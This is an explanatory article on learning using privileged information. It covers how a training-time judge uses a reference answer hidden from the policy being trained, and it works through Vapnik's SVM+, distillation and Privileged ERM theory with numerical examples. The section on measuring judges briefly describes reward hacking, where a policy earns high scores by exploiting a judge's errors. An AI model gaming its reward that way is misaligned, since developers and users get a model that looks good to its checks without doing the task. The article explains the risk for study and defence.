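# Learning using privileged information: giving a training-time judge a reference answer the policy never sees

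## The policy, the judge and the reference answer

Learning using privileged information means training a machine-learning system on examples that include extra information it won't have when people later use it. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, named the approach and gave it its first mathematical treatment. In language model training, the extra information is often a correct answer. A separate grader scores the model's attempts at a question, and developers can give the grader the correct answer without showing it to the model. Comparing an attempt with a correct answer takes less skill than answering the question, and schools give examiners an answer key for much the same reason.

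The *policy* is the language model being trained, which produces the responses. The *judge* is the program, model or person that scores each response, and the score is the *reward*. A *reference answer* is an answer or worked solution that the developers consider correct. Only the judge sees it, not the policy. It is one kind of *privileged information*, which is any information about a training example that is available during training but not when the model is used.

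### One round of training

Reinforcement learning improves a policy through repeated trial and scoring, a cycle that OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* summarises as "sample, grade, update". First, the policy receives a question and writes several responses, which differ because a language model picks each word or word fragment at random according to a set of probabilities. The judge then gives each response a score. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new questions.

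*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, presents the update as the direction in which to move the weights to make a given response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. The weights move in that direction if the number is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

The raw reward seldom serves as that number. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a common alternative. At each step the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, 512 in all, and the algorithm compared every response with the others written for the same question:

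advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the judge awards 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and 4 of the 16 responses are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If all 16 responses earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. This is why OpenAI warns that a model that never succeeds on a task cannot improve this way.

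If the judge wrongly accepts one of the twelve incorrect responses, five responses have a reward of 1 and an advantage of about +1.48. The update then makes the wrong response more likely and gives it the same weight as each of the four correct ones, because the algorithm has no information about correctness beyond the judge's scores.

### Three kinds of judge

Training usually produces too many responses for people to score. One of DeepSeek's training runs lasted 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, or more than five million responses in total. Developers therefore rely on automatic judges, which fall into three kinds.

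A *fixed program* applies a written rule. It may check that the policy's final answer matches the reference answer character for character, test whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, or run the policy's code against test cases. Such programs take little compute and give the same result every time, but they apply their rules literally. OpenAI's companion guide *Graders* warns that a strict text comparison will mark down a response for writing 1 where the reference has 1.0, or for abbreviating the name of a state.

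A *trained reward model* is a language model that developers have altered to return a single number instead of text. It usually learns from pairs of responses to the same request, with a label showing which response is better. DeepSeek assembled 66,000 such pairs for its helpfulness judge. An earlier DeepSeek model compared the responses in each pair four times, with their order shuffled, and the developers kept only the pairs with a clear gap in score. The finished reward model can score any response, including responses to questions with no single right answer.

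A *prompted language model*, often called an LLM judge, is a general-purpose model that receives written grading instructions and replies with a verdict. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses several kinds of judge: exact text matching for one group of questions, an equivalence checker for mathematics and test cases for code. For several other question sets, including trivia and medical exams, a small language model receives the question, the true answer and the policy's answer, and replies yes or no. This judge is not shown the policy's reasoning, to keep it from biasing the verdict.

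The line between a reward model and a prompted judge is not sharp. Some developers, for example, take a general-purpose language model and train it further only to check responses against reference answers.

### Scoring with and without a reference

What a judge receives is a separate matter from what kind of judge it is. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, define two forms of reward. In *reference-free* scoring the reward depends on the question q and the response r:

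reward = R(q, r)

In *reference-based* scoring the judge has a third input:

reward = R(q, reference, r)

A program that compares strings needs a reference answer, while the usual reward model, trained on preferences, works without one. A prompted language model can judge with or without a reference, so it allows the cleanest comparison. An experimenter can keep the judge, the question and the response fixed and change only whether the prompt includes the reference answer.

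The policy's input is the same in both cases. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines the aim of reference-based training as finding the policy π that maximises the average of the reward R(y, y\*), where y\* is the reference answer and y is a response drawn from π(y | x), the policy's distribution over responses given the question x. The reference is used to compute the reward but is never part of the policy's input.

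### A lease-accounting question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) introduces BFF-Bench, a set of business and finance questions built with financial professionals to test LLM judges. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years, starting on April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on March 31, 2024, and $9,000 on March 31, 2025. The task is to work out how the lease affects her financial statements for the year ending December 31, 2023, under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases.

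The reference answer is a worked solution. Telephones count as low-value assets, so the standard lets Abigail record the payments as an expense over the lease. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is $10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875. She has paid $3,000 of that, so she must record the other $4,875 as an accrued expense, a cost incurred but not yet paid.

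Suppose the policy's response correctly classes the telephones as low-value assets. It then adds the two payments that fall within the first twelve months of the lease, $3,000 and $9,000, and takes nine-twelfths of the total, reporting an expense of $9,000 and an accrual of $6,000. The layout is orderly, the terminology is right and every multiplication is correct, but the response spreads only the first year's payments when it should have spread the whole $21,000 evenly over two years.

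Checking the sums will not reveal this mistake, so a judge without the reference has to answer the question itself. It has to apply the standard's treatment of low-value leases, work out that the yearly charge is $10,500, and arrive at $7,875 before it can reject $9,000. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that, on questions with a single answer, a judge with no reference, rubric or outside evidence has no source of truth except its own ability to solve the problem. A judge that lacks the accounting knowledge still has to return a verdict, and it has little to go on except how convincing the response looks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues more generally that a judge in this position measures plausibility rather than correctness.

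With the reference answer, the judge can compare the response's $9,000 with the correct $7,875 and reject the response, even if it knows nothing about leases. It would still have to recognise that a response is correct if it does the same calculation differently, for example by dividing the $21,000 into 24 monthly charges of $875 and counting nine of them. Another response might reach $7,875 by faulty reasoning. The graders for Krumdick and colleagues had instructions to mark such responses wrong too, which is far easier with a full solution than with the final figure alone.

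Krumdick and colleagues prompt the LLM judges differently for the two tasks. Without a reference answer, they tell the judge to identify mistakes in the response and rule it correct or incorrect. With one, they state that "the reference answer is always correct" and tell the judge to begin by comparing the response with it.

### The forms a reference takes

A reference answer can be as short as one number or as long as a proof. The shortest ones work well with fixed programs. The references in VerifyBench are numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice letters and short strings of text, and Yan and colleagues left out proofs and open-ended questions. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) lists longer forms, but they go to a part of the training system other than the judge.

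| Form | Example | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Expense $7,875, accrual $4,875 | Whether the result matches |
| Worked solution or proof sketch | The lease calculation, line by line | The result and the steps towards it |
| Rubric | A weighted list of things a good response must do | Each item separately |
| Gold code patch | A change to a program that is known to fix a bug | Whether the policy's change does the same job |
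| Solved puzzle grid | A completed Sudoku | Each entry, even in an unfinished attempt |

A rubric differs a little from a reference answer because it describes a good response without necessarily supplying one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an approach in which a prompted model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts by weight. A rubric for the lease question might give a weight of 1 to treating the telephones as low-value assets, 2 to spreading $21,000 evenly over two years, and 2 to reporting $7,875. The mistaken response meets only the first criterion, so it scores 1 out of 5, but it would score 0 against the final answer alone. Partial credit can separate responses that would tie under an all-or-nothing score.

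### Who has the reference, and when

Developers can separate the reference answer from the policy's input by putting them in different fields of a data file. In OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company is now winding down, each row of training data has the question in a field called "messages" and the reference values in separate fields. The policy receives the messages, and a template copies the reference values into the judge's prompt, next to the policy's response.

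The policy doesn't see the reference because, with the answer in its prompt, it could earn full marks by copying, and the updates would reinforce copying. Copying would fail when a user later asks about a different lease, because the user has no answer to supply. When only the judge sees the reference, the policy practises with only the question, which is all it will have in use, and the reference affects it only through the scores. Neither the reference nor the judge is needed after training.

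### Measuring a judge, and gaming one

To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with those of human experts. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters when most responses deserve the same verdict. If experts accept 90 of 100 responses and a judge accepts all 100, the judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but kappa is 0.

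A judge that scores well on that test may still be a poor judge for training, because training changes the policy's responses. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy earns high scores by exploiting errors in the judge rather than by doing the task well. OpenAI suggests checking whether a model that scores highly with the automatic judge scores poorly with human experts. Because of this danger, DeepSeek's developers did not use trained reward models for their reasoning tasks and used fixed programs instead.

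A reference answer seems a natural defence against responses that are plausible but wrong, because the judge can compare each response with it. But the professionals behind BFF-Bench needed about an hour to write, clean and verify each question and its answer, and a judge told to treat the reference as always correct may repeat any mistake in it. When does showing the judge the answer help, by how much, and at what risk?

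## Vapnik's definition of privileged information

In machine learning, a teacher usually only labels each training example with the right answer, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those labels. Human teachers also explain, compare and comment, and their students seem to need far fewer examples than machines do. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) start from this contrast in *Learning Using Privileged Information* and formally add the teacher's remarks to learning theory. Under their definition, the remarks can contain many kinds of information, but the finished rule must work without them.

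### Triplets in place of pairs

In the classical setting, the training data are pairs (x, y). Here x describes an example, such as the pixels of a medical image, and y is its label, +1 or −1. From a fixed set of allowed rules, the algorithm looks for the rule f(x) that will make the fewest errors on new examples. Learning using privileged information, or LUPI, replaces the pairs with triplets:

(x₁, x₁\*, y₁), …, (xₙ, xₙ\*, yₙ)

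The new element, x\*, is the privileged information, which a teacher supplies for each training example. It can take a completely different form from x. The algorithm's goal is still to choose, from the same set of rules, one that works on new examples given x alone. So x\* can affect which rule the algorithm picks, but it is never an input to that rule.

One of Vapnik and Izmailov's examples is a rule that predicts how a patient will be doing three weeks after surgery, using only what doctors know before the operation. For past patients, the hospital also has records of complications during the operation and symptoms in the two weeks after it. Another example is a rule that classifies biopsy images as cancerous or not. Here x\* is a pathologist's written report, with phrases such as "aggressive proliferation of cells of type A among cells of type B". A surgeon in the middle of an operation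 can't wait for a report, so the rule has to work from the pixels.

The pathologist's report describes the same image that the rule receives, so it draws out what is already in x. Vapnik and Izmailov point out that no rule based on such reports can beat the best rule based on the images. Surgical complications, by contrast, are new facts. A rule given them might beat any rule restricted to what doctors knew before the operation, and no amount of training would close that gap.

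Vapnik first described the idea in 2006, in an afterword to the reissue of his earlier book *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*. He called it "learning using hidden information", although the training algorithm can see the information throughout training. In a footnote to *A New Learning Paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) changed "hidden" to "privileged", saying the new word better reflected the core idea.

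### Margin and slack

Vapnik's first method for using x\* extends the *support vector machine* (SVM), a classifier that Vapnik co-invented. Suppose an SVM has to classify biopsies from a single number x, a score for how densely the cells are packed. Two benign images have scores of 1 and 4, and two cancerous ones have scores of 6 and 9. The SVM computes

f(x) = wx + b

and classifies an image as cancerous (+1) if f(x) is positive and as benign (−1) if it is negative.

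Any threshold between 4 and 6 would separate these four images. The SVM picks the one with the widest gap on either side, because a slightly different new image is then less likely to fall on the wrong side. It requires y·f(x) to be at least 1 for every training example. The gap between the points where f(x) = −1 and f(x) = +1 is 2/|w| wide, so the smallest |w| that meets the requirement gives the widest gap. The *margin* is half of that gap, the distance from the threshold to the nearest examples. Here the solution is f(x) = x − 5, which puts the threshold at 5.

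Now add a fifth image with a score of 7. It shows cancer, but a clerk has recorded it as benign. No threshold can put 6 on the cancerous side and 7 on the benign side, so the requirement has to give way somewhere. The SVM therefore allows each example a *slack* ξᵢ (the Greek letter xi), the amount by which it falls short of the required 1:

minimise ½w² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to yᵢ(wxᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

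An example with zero slack meets the requirement. An example with slack between 0 and 1 is on the correct side of the threshold but too close to it, and one with slack above 1 is on the wrong side. The constant C sets how heavily training penalizes slack.

With C = 1, the solution for the five images is f(x) = 0.4x − 2.6, which moves the threshold to 6.5. The images at 6 and 7 each have a slack of 1.2, and the SVM now classifies the cancer at 6 as benign. The old rule, f(x) = x − 5, would have classified all five patients correctly, but it has a slack of 3 for the image at 7, which makes its SVM objective 3.5, against 2.48 for the new solution. Nobody can tell from the scores and labels alone which of the two neighbouring labels is wrong. The threshold should be 5 if the label at 7 is wrong and 8 if the label at 6 is wrong, and the SVM puts it halfway between.

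### SVM+: predicting the slack

A pathologist who looked at the five images could settle the matter. Let x\* be 1 if the pathologist's note casts doubt on the recorded label and 0 if it doesn't, so that only the image at 7 has x\* = 1. SVM+, Vapnik's extension of the SVM, no longer chooses each slack freely. A second function, the *correcting function*, has to predict it from x\*:

ξᵢ = w̃xᵢ\* + b̃

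Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in a paper that is also called *Learning Using Privileged Information*, write the full problem in a form that, for one-dimensional x and x\*, becomes:

minimise ½(w² + γw̃²) + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to yᵢ(wxᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0, with ξᵢ = w̃xᵢ\* + b̃

The algorithm finds w, b, w̃ and b̃ together. The w² term keeps the rule simple, and the constant γ sets how strongly the algorithm keeps the correcting function simple too.

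In the biopsy example, the four images without a doubtful note must all have the same slack, b̃. The ordinary SVM gave the image at 6 a slack of 1.2, so keeping that slack under SVM+ would mean giving the other three 1.2 as well. The total slack, including the image at 7, would then rise from 2.4 to 6. Setting b̃ to 0 and assigning all the slack to the doubtful image gives a lower objective. With C = 1 and γ = 0.1, the exact solution is w = 1, b = −5, w̃ = 3 and b̃ = 0, which puts the threshold back at 5.

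| Score x | Recorded label | Doubt x\* | Slack in SVM | Slack in SVM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Cancer | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 7 | Benign (wrong) | 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 9 | Cancer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the pathologist had doubted the image at 6 instead, the same scores and labels would have produced a threshold of 8. SVM+ doesn't check whether the teacher's notes are correct, so a mistaken note would have moved the threshold just as far in the wrong direction.

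After training, the developers keep f(x) = x − 5 and discard the correcting function. That function needs a note as input, and a new image comes without one. Its output, the slack, would also be useless, because slack measures how far a training example falls short of its recorded label, and a new image has no label yet.

SVM+ assumes that examples that are hard to separate using x\* are also hard to separate using x, according to *Fruit Loops and Learning*, a blog post that introduces the method. If this is false, a developer can choose a very small γ. The method then falls back to the ordinary SVM, as Gavrilov (2012) notes in *SVM+*, a set of slides based on the 2009 paper. This works if the correcting function is flexible enough to give every example its own slack. SVM+ also needs more tuning, because it has four settings to choose and the SVM has two.

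The early experiments used very different kinds of x\*. Vapnik's undated lecture slides, *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, describe one in which classifiers sorted proteins into families by their amino-acid sequences. The privileged information was each protein's three-dimensional structure, which takes a lot of time and work to determine. SVM+ had a lower error rate than the SVM in 66 of 77 comparisons, and in 22 of them it cut the error by a factor of 2.5 or more. For one pair of families the error fell from 43.3% to 6.7%. For another it stayed at 36.2%, although a classifier that used the structures as input made no errors.

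In another experiment, the rule classified handwritten digits as 5s or 8s from images of 10 by 10 pixels, and x\* was an impressionistic description of each digit, such as "a sportsman or a warrior". The researchers turned the descriptions into scores on scales such as hard, aggressive and upward-seeking.

### What x\* amounts to in SVM+

Lapin and colleagues asked whether the same knowledge could reach the learner without x\*. They compared SVM+ with the *weighted SVM*, a well-known method that replaces the common price C with a separate price cᵢ for each example:

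minimise ½w² + c₁ξ₁ + … + cₙξₙ

They proved that for any SVM+ solution there is a set of weights with which a weighted SVM learns the same rule, except that the weighted SVM sometimes leaves a range of equally good values for b. To check this on the handwritten digits, they trained SVM+, calculated the weights from its solution, and gave them to a weighted SVM that had no access to the descriptions. The two classifiers were identical once they had copied the value of b as well.

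For the five biopsies, the weights are 1.15 for the image at 4, 2.45 for the one at 6 and 1.3 for the one at 7. The remaining 0.1 can go to any of the correctly labelled images. The total is 5, the same as when every image has a weight of 1. The weight of the mislabelled image has gone up, but the image loses its influence because the weight of its neighbour at 6 has gone up much more, with weight taken from the easy images at 1 and 9.

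This is a general feature of SVM+, and it explains why the weighted SVM can do things that SVM+ can't. At the solution, the average of the weights is C, and the sum of (cᵢ − C)xᵢ\* equals γw̃. It follows that

(c₁ − C)ξ₁ + … + (cₙ − C)ξₙ = γw̃² ≥ 0

So, on balance, examples with a lot of slack have more than the average weight. Lapin and colleagues construct a case that breaks this condition with three points: x = 1 with label +1, x = 2 with label −1, and x = 3 with label +1. With weights of 4, 6 and 2, the weighted SVM finds the rule f(x) = 3 − 2x, which classifies the first two points correctly and gives the third a slack of 4. The weighted average of the slacks is 0.67, below their plain average of 1.33, so no choice of x\*, C or γ will lead SVM+ to that rule.

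In a larger dataset the restriction often does no harm, because SVM+ can lower the weights of easy examples that don't affect the rule anyway. The result in the other direction shows how little SVM+ takes from privileged information. A pathologist's report can run to a page, but SVM+ uses it only to set one number per training example, which determines how much that example counts. The rule gains no information from the report about what a proliferating cell looks like. Good weights could also come from other sources. Lapin and colleagues had three people rate 100 digit images on a five-point scale, with 16 ratings per image, and turned the average ratings into weights. These improved the weighted SVM when there were few training examples, though the benefit faded as the number grew.

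A judge's verdict reaches a language model in a similarly narrow form, as one score per response, however long the reference answer is.

### Knowledge transfer

Vapnik and Izmailov also describe a mechanism, *knowledge transfer*, that passes on some of the content of x\*. It has four steps:

1. Train a rule that predicts y from x\* alone. Pathologists' reports use a small, specialised vocabulary, whereas pixels can depict anything, so a much simpler set of rules will do.
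2. Break this rule into a small number of components, each of which is a function of x\*.
3. For each component, train a separate function that predicts its value from x.
4. Combine the predicted components into a rule that needs only x.

They tried a simple version on aerial video, where the task was to detect targets on the ground. A low-resolution, wide-angle camera supplied 15 features as x. During training, a high-resolution camera with a narrow view supplied another 116 features as x\*. They trained functions to predict each of the 116 features from the 15, then trained an SVM on the original and predicted features together. With 192 training examples, the largest number they tried, this closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between an SVM using only the wide-angle features and one using the high-resolution features. The SVM with real high-resolution features still made only half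 as many errors as the one with predicted features.

The rule must be broken into several components. A linear rule on x\* has only one, its own output, and predicting that output from x is generally as hard as the original problem, so Vapnik and Izmailov expect no improvement in that case. With several components, each may be easier to learn than the whole, but this is not always true. In *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) object to reconstructing x\* in full, because writing a medical report from an image is probably harder than deciding whether the image shows cancer.

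### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz and colleagues, who include Vapnik, proposed a method that avoids the reconstruction and works with any kind of model. They call it *generalized distillation*. First, a teacher model learns to predict y from x\*. The teacher then produces a *soft label* s for each training example, which is a probability for each class instead of a single verdict. A setting called the temperature controls how far the method evens out these probabilities. Finally, a student model learns from x alone by minimising

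(1 − λ) × loss(y, prediction) + λ × loss(s, prediction)

Each loss measures how far the student's prediction is from its target. The student learns only from the recorded labels when λ = 0 and only from the teacher's predictions when λ = 1. For the mislabelled biopsy, a teacher trained on the reports might give cancer a probability of 0.8 despite the recorded label. Imitating the teacher would then reduce the effect of the clerk's error on the student.

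Ordinary distillation, in which a small model imitates a large one, is the special case where both receive the same input. In Vapnik's setting, the teacher can be the simpler model because it has better information. In self-distillation of language models, one model fills both roles and receives the extra information in its prompt only when it acts as the teacher.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran four simulations to find out when this works. Each had 200 training examples with 50 features and 10,000 test examples, and the researchers repeated it 100 times. The accuracies on the test examples were:

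| Content of x\* | Student without x\* in training | Student with distillation | Model that has x\* at test time too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary, where the labels contain errors | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| The features without their measurement noise | 68% | 70% | 90% |
| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| The three features that matter, different for every example | 55% | 56% | 96% |

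The distance from the boundary reveals which labels are wrong, and the list of three relevant features identifies the 47 that the student can ignore. Both kinds of knowledge remain useful for new examples. Noise-free features for the training examples don't help the student remove noise from a new one, because the noise in each example is independent. The rise from 68% to 70% with these features was not statistically significant. In the last simulation, x\* carries information about the right rule, but the student was a linear model and no linear rule on x could express it.

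A model that reads x\* did very well in all four simulations, so its accuracy is a poor guide to whether x\* will help a student. The protein families whose error rate stayed at 36.2% fit the same pattern.

### Borderline cases

Vapnik's triplet separates the label, y, from the privileged information, x\*, which is whatever else the teacher adds. Without this separation, labels would count as privileged information because they are available in training and absent in use, and all supervised learning would be LUPI. The label for a different task can still serve as x\*. For example, Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a model to predict the forces at seven joints of a robot arm from 21 measurements. Their teacher predicted the force at each joint from the forces at the other six, which are the labels for the other six tasks.

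A *feature that is missing only at test time* counts as privileged information, even if it is an ordinary measurement rather than an explanation. The high-resolution camera is an example. The definition depends on when the information is available, not on what kind it is. If the feature is missing for some new examples but present for others, the problem is different, because a good rule should use the feature whenever it is present.

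Whether *a hint that the learner itself can read* counts as privileged information depends on what "learner" means. The training algorithm may read x\*, and in SVM+ it reads all of it, but the trained rule must not. If developers include the hint in the rule's input during training, they get a rule f(x, x\*), which nobody can apply to a new example that has no hint. If the hint is also available when the rule is used, like a textbook page that accompanies every question, it is part of x.

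The reference answer for the lease question, an expense of $7,875, can take different places in the triplet, depending on the model. For a model that learns to predict the figure, the figure is the label y and the worked solution is x\*. A policy in reinforcement learning never receives either one as a target to imitate, so for the policy both are privileged in the broader sense of being available only in training. The judge has the reference answer every time it scores a response, so for the judge it is an ordinary input, part of x, rather than privileged information.

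## Why privileged information can reduce the number of examples needed

A learner needs many more examples to find a good rule when every rule makes errors on the training data than when some rule fits the data without errors. Vapnik and several co-authors argued that privileged information, in the form of a good teacher's remarks, can let the learner succeed with few examples even when every rule makes errors. Their argument is about classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and its later steps depend on assumptions about the teacher that are hard to check.

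### Fast and slow rates

The *sample complexity* of a problem is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence. It depends on how rich the set of allowed rules is, which is usually measured by the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that put a threshold on a line and call either side positive can give two points all four possible labellings, but they can't label three points positive, negative, positive in order, so d = 2.

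Vapnik and Izmailov start from two standard bounds. If some rule in the set labels every training example correctly, the data are *separable*. With probability 1 − δ, such a rule has an error rate on new examples of at most about

(d + ln(1/δ)) / n

where n is the number of training examples. If no rule manages this, the rule with the fewest training errors has an error rate of at most about

training error rate + √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

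Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the term that shrinks with more data falls as 1/n for separable data and as 1/√n otherwise, where n is the number of examples. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference by comparing 320 examples with 100,000. Since √100,000 is about 316, the 1/n term is about as small after 320 examples as the 1/√n term is after 100,000.

The gap comes from how a learner discards bad rules. With separable data, one mistake is enough to discard a rule. A rule that is wrong 1% of the time has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of getting through 500 examples without a mistake. With non-separable data, every rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. Suppose one rule is wrong on 25% of examples and another on 26%. Over 500 examples, chance alone moves each observed rate by about two percentage points, twice the difference between the rules. Halving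 that noise takes four times as many examples.

### An oracle that supplies the slacks

Vapnik and Izmailov explain the gap for support vector machines (SVMs) by counting unknowns. With separable data, an SVM uses n examples to find the N weights of its rule. With non-separable data, it also has to find a slack for every example, which makes N + n unknowns, always more than the number of examples. In the biopsy problem, the SVM had to find one weight and five slacks from five images.

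Vapnik and Izmailov call this explanation a "guess", and the count does overstate the difficulty. The slacks are not free to take any value, because once the learner has chosen a rule, the smallest permissible slack for each example follows from it. To support the guess, they imagine a teacher with perfect knowledge, an oracle, who gives the learner the slack ξᵢ⁰ that each training example would have under the best rule in the set. The learner then needs only to find a rule that satisfies

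yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ⁰ for every training example

Their Proposition 1 shows that, with probability 1 − δ, the error rate of any such rule is at most that of the best rule plus about (d + ln(1/δ))/n. The excess error therefore falls at the fast rate of 1/n, even though the data are not separable.

In the biopsy problem, the oracle would report the slacks of the rule f(x) = x − 5, which are 3 for the image at 7, which the clerk mislabelled as benign, and 0 for the others. The images at 4 and 6 require f(4) ≤ −1 and f(6) ≥ 1, so the slope must be at least 1. The image at 7 requires f(7) ≤ 2. Only f(x) = x − 5 meets all three conditions. The learner no longer has to weigh one mistake against another, because each candidate rule either meets the conditions or fails them, as with separable data.

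However, the oracle gives the learner a great deal of information. It must already know the best rule, and giving the learner a slack of 3 for the image at 7 amounts to telling it that f(7) = 2.

### A teacher who does not know the slacks

A real teacher supplies remarks x\*, and the learner has to work out from them which examples to excuse. It chooses a correcting function f\*(x\*), from a set with VC dimension d\*, at the same time as it chooses the rule. Where f\* is negative, the rule must classify the example correctly. Where f\* is positive, the rule may get it wrong. Proposition 2 in Vapnik and Izmailov's paper says that, with probability 1 − δ, the error rate of the resulting rule is at most

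P(f\*(x\*) ≥ 0) + a term of about (d + d\* + ln(1/δ)) / n

The right term falls at the fast rate. The left term is the share of all examples, including new ones, that the correcting function excuses. The learner can only estimate this share from its training sample, and in standard situations the share approaches its best possible value at the slow rate, √(d\*/n). So the slow rate now applies to learning from the teacher's remarks instead of from the original data.

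Privileged information therefore speeds up learning only if the learner can find a good correcting function faster than usual. Vapnik and Izmailov note that this can happen for special kinds of x\*, and they also guess that a really intelligent teacher can provide them. On this account, a good teacher's remarks make it easy to predict which examples the best rule will get wrong.

### Privileged ERM

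*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) means choosing the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data. Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, extended it to an algorithm called Privileged ERM, which generalizes SVM+ to other losses and other sets of rules. It chooses a rule f and a correcting function φ together, by minimising the total over the training examples of

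(1/C) × loss of φ(x\*) + max(0, loss of f(x) − loss of φ(x\*))

Suppose both losses are either 0 or 1, and say that φ flags an example when its loss on that example is 1. A flagged example adds 1/C to the objective, whether or not f classifies it correctly. An unflagged example adds 1 if f misclassifies it and 0 otherwise. When C is above 1, a flagged example therefore adds less than an unflagged one that f misclassifies.

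In the five-biopsy example, thresholds of 5 and 8 tie under ordinary ERM, because the first misclassifies only the image at 7 and the second only the image at 6. Knowing which label the pathologist doubted breaks the tie. Let C = 2, and let φ depend only on whether the pathologist doubted the recorded label. Flagging the one doubtful image and setting the threshold at 5 gives an objective value of 0.5. With a threshold of 8, the value is at least 1, because φ can't flag the image at 6 without flagging all four images whose labels the pathologist trusts.

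Pechyony and Vapnik make three assumptions to prove that Privileged ERM learns fast:

- The set of correcting functions includes at least one that flags every mistake of some rule in the ordinary set.
- One such function matches the best rule exactly. It flags the examples that the best rule gets wrong and no others.
- If a correcting function flags fewer examples than this ideal one, and so leaves some of its partner rule's mistakes unflagged, those mistakes make up at least a fixed share of all examples. The learner can then detect them.

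The exact match is the demanding requirement, since it asks the teacher's remarks to reveal precisely where the best rule fails. Under these assumptions, with probability 1 − δ and for n > VD²,

error of learned rule ≤ error of best rule + (CKD/n) × (V ln(n/(VD²)) + ln(1/δ))

Here V is d + d\*, and K is a constant that the theorem does not specify. D describes how hard it is to tell the best candidate from its rivals. For each rival, the difference between its loss and the best candidate's loss on a random example has a variance and a mean. D is at least as large as the largest ratio of that variance to that mean. It is large when a rival is almost as good as the best candidate but makes different mistakes.

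If no correcting function matches the best rule exactly, the excess still shrinks as 1/n, but the guarantee converges to the loss of the best usable correcting function, which may be much higher than the error of the best rule.

Ordinary ERM satisfies a similar bound with its own values of V and D. Its error therefore falls at the fast rate once n is large enough, even with non-separable data, and a good teacher reduces how large n must be.

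### Four points on a line

Pechyony and Vapnik constructed an example in which the teacher brings it forward a long way. Every example is one of four points on a line, and the rules are thresholds that can face either way, so d = 2. A small number ε controls the difficulty. The best rule has an error rate of 1/4 − 2ε and its closest rival one of 1/4 + ε. With ε = 0.01 these are 23% and 26%, and the two rules make their mistakes on different points. D is then just under 1/(6ε), or about 16.7, and the fast-rate bound for ordinary learning applies only when

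n > 2 × (1/(6ε))² = 1/(18ε²) ≈ 556

By a rough calculation, an ordinary learner with 100 training examples would wrongly choose the rival about one time in three, because the rival happens to make fewer training errors than the best rule. With 556 examples, this would still happen about one time in six.

The teacher assigns each of the four points a partner on a second line, where the correcting functions are also thresholds, so d\* = 2. Each correcting function predicts the label from x\* and flags the examples where its own prediction is wrong. The teacher arranges the partners so that one correcting function flags exactly the mistakes of the best rule, 23% of examples, while none flags exactly the mistakes of the rival. Any correcting function that covers all the rival's mistakes has to flag at least half of all examples. The learner now has to distinguish 23% from 50% instead of 23% from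 26%. With C = 2.6, D falls to 1.71, and the fast-rate bound applies when

n > (2 + 2) × 1.71² ≈ 11.7

The threshold for privileged learning does not depend on ε. With ε = 0.001, ordinary learning would need more than 55,000 examples to reach its fast-rate regime, while privileged learning would still need 12.

The numbers 12 and 556 mark where the fast-rate bound begins to apply, not how many examples a learner needs to reach a particular error rate. The teacher in the example is also unusually well informed, because Pechyony and Vapnik knew which rival they had to rule out and designed the privileged information to do it.

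### How rich the privileged information can be

The bound uses d + d\* because Pechyony and Vapnik believed that the VC dimension of the combined loss, over all pairs of a rule and a correcting function, equals the sum of the two separate dimensions. Sharoni and Sabato (2023) showed in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* that this is false. They traced the mistake to two swapped quantifiers in the proof and gave a counterexample small enough to check by hand.

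Suppose three examples all have the true label 0, and each function is written as its outputs on them. The ordinary rules are 000, 001, 100 and 110. The correcting functions are 000, 001, 010 and 101, where a 1 means "ignore this example". Neither set can label any two of the examples in all four ways, so each has a VC dimension of 1. With C = 1, a pair has a combined loss of 1 on an example if the rule is wrong there or the correcting function flags it. The rule 001 with the correcting function 010 gives the loss pattern 011, and 110 with 001 gives 111. Together, the pairs produce all eight patterns, so the combined dimension is 3, which is more than the sum of the two separate dimensions. Sharoni and Sabato join d copies of this construction to obtain two sets of dimension d whose combination has dimension 3d.

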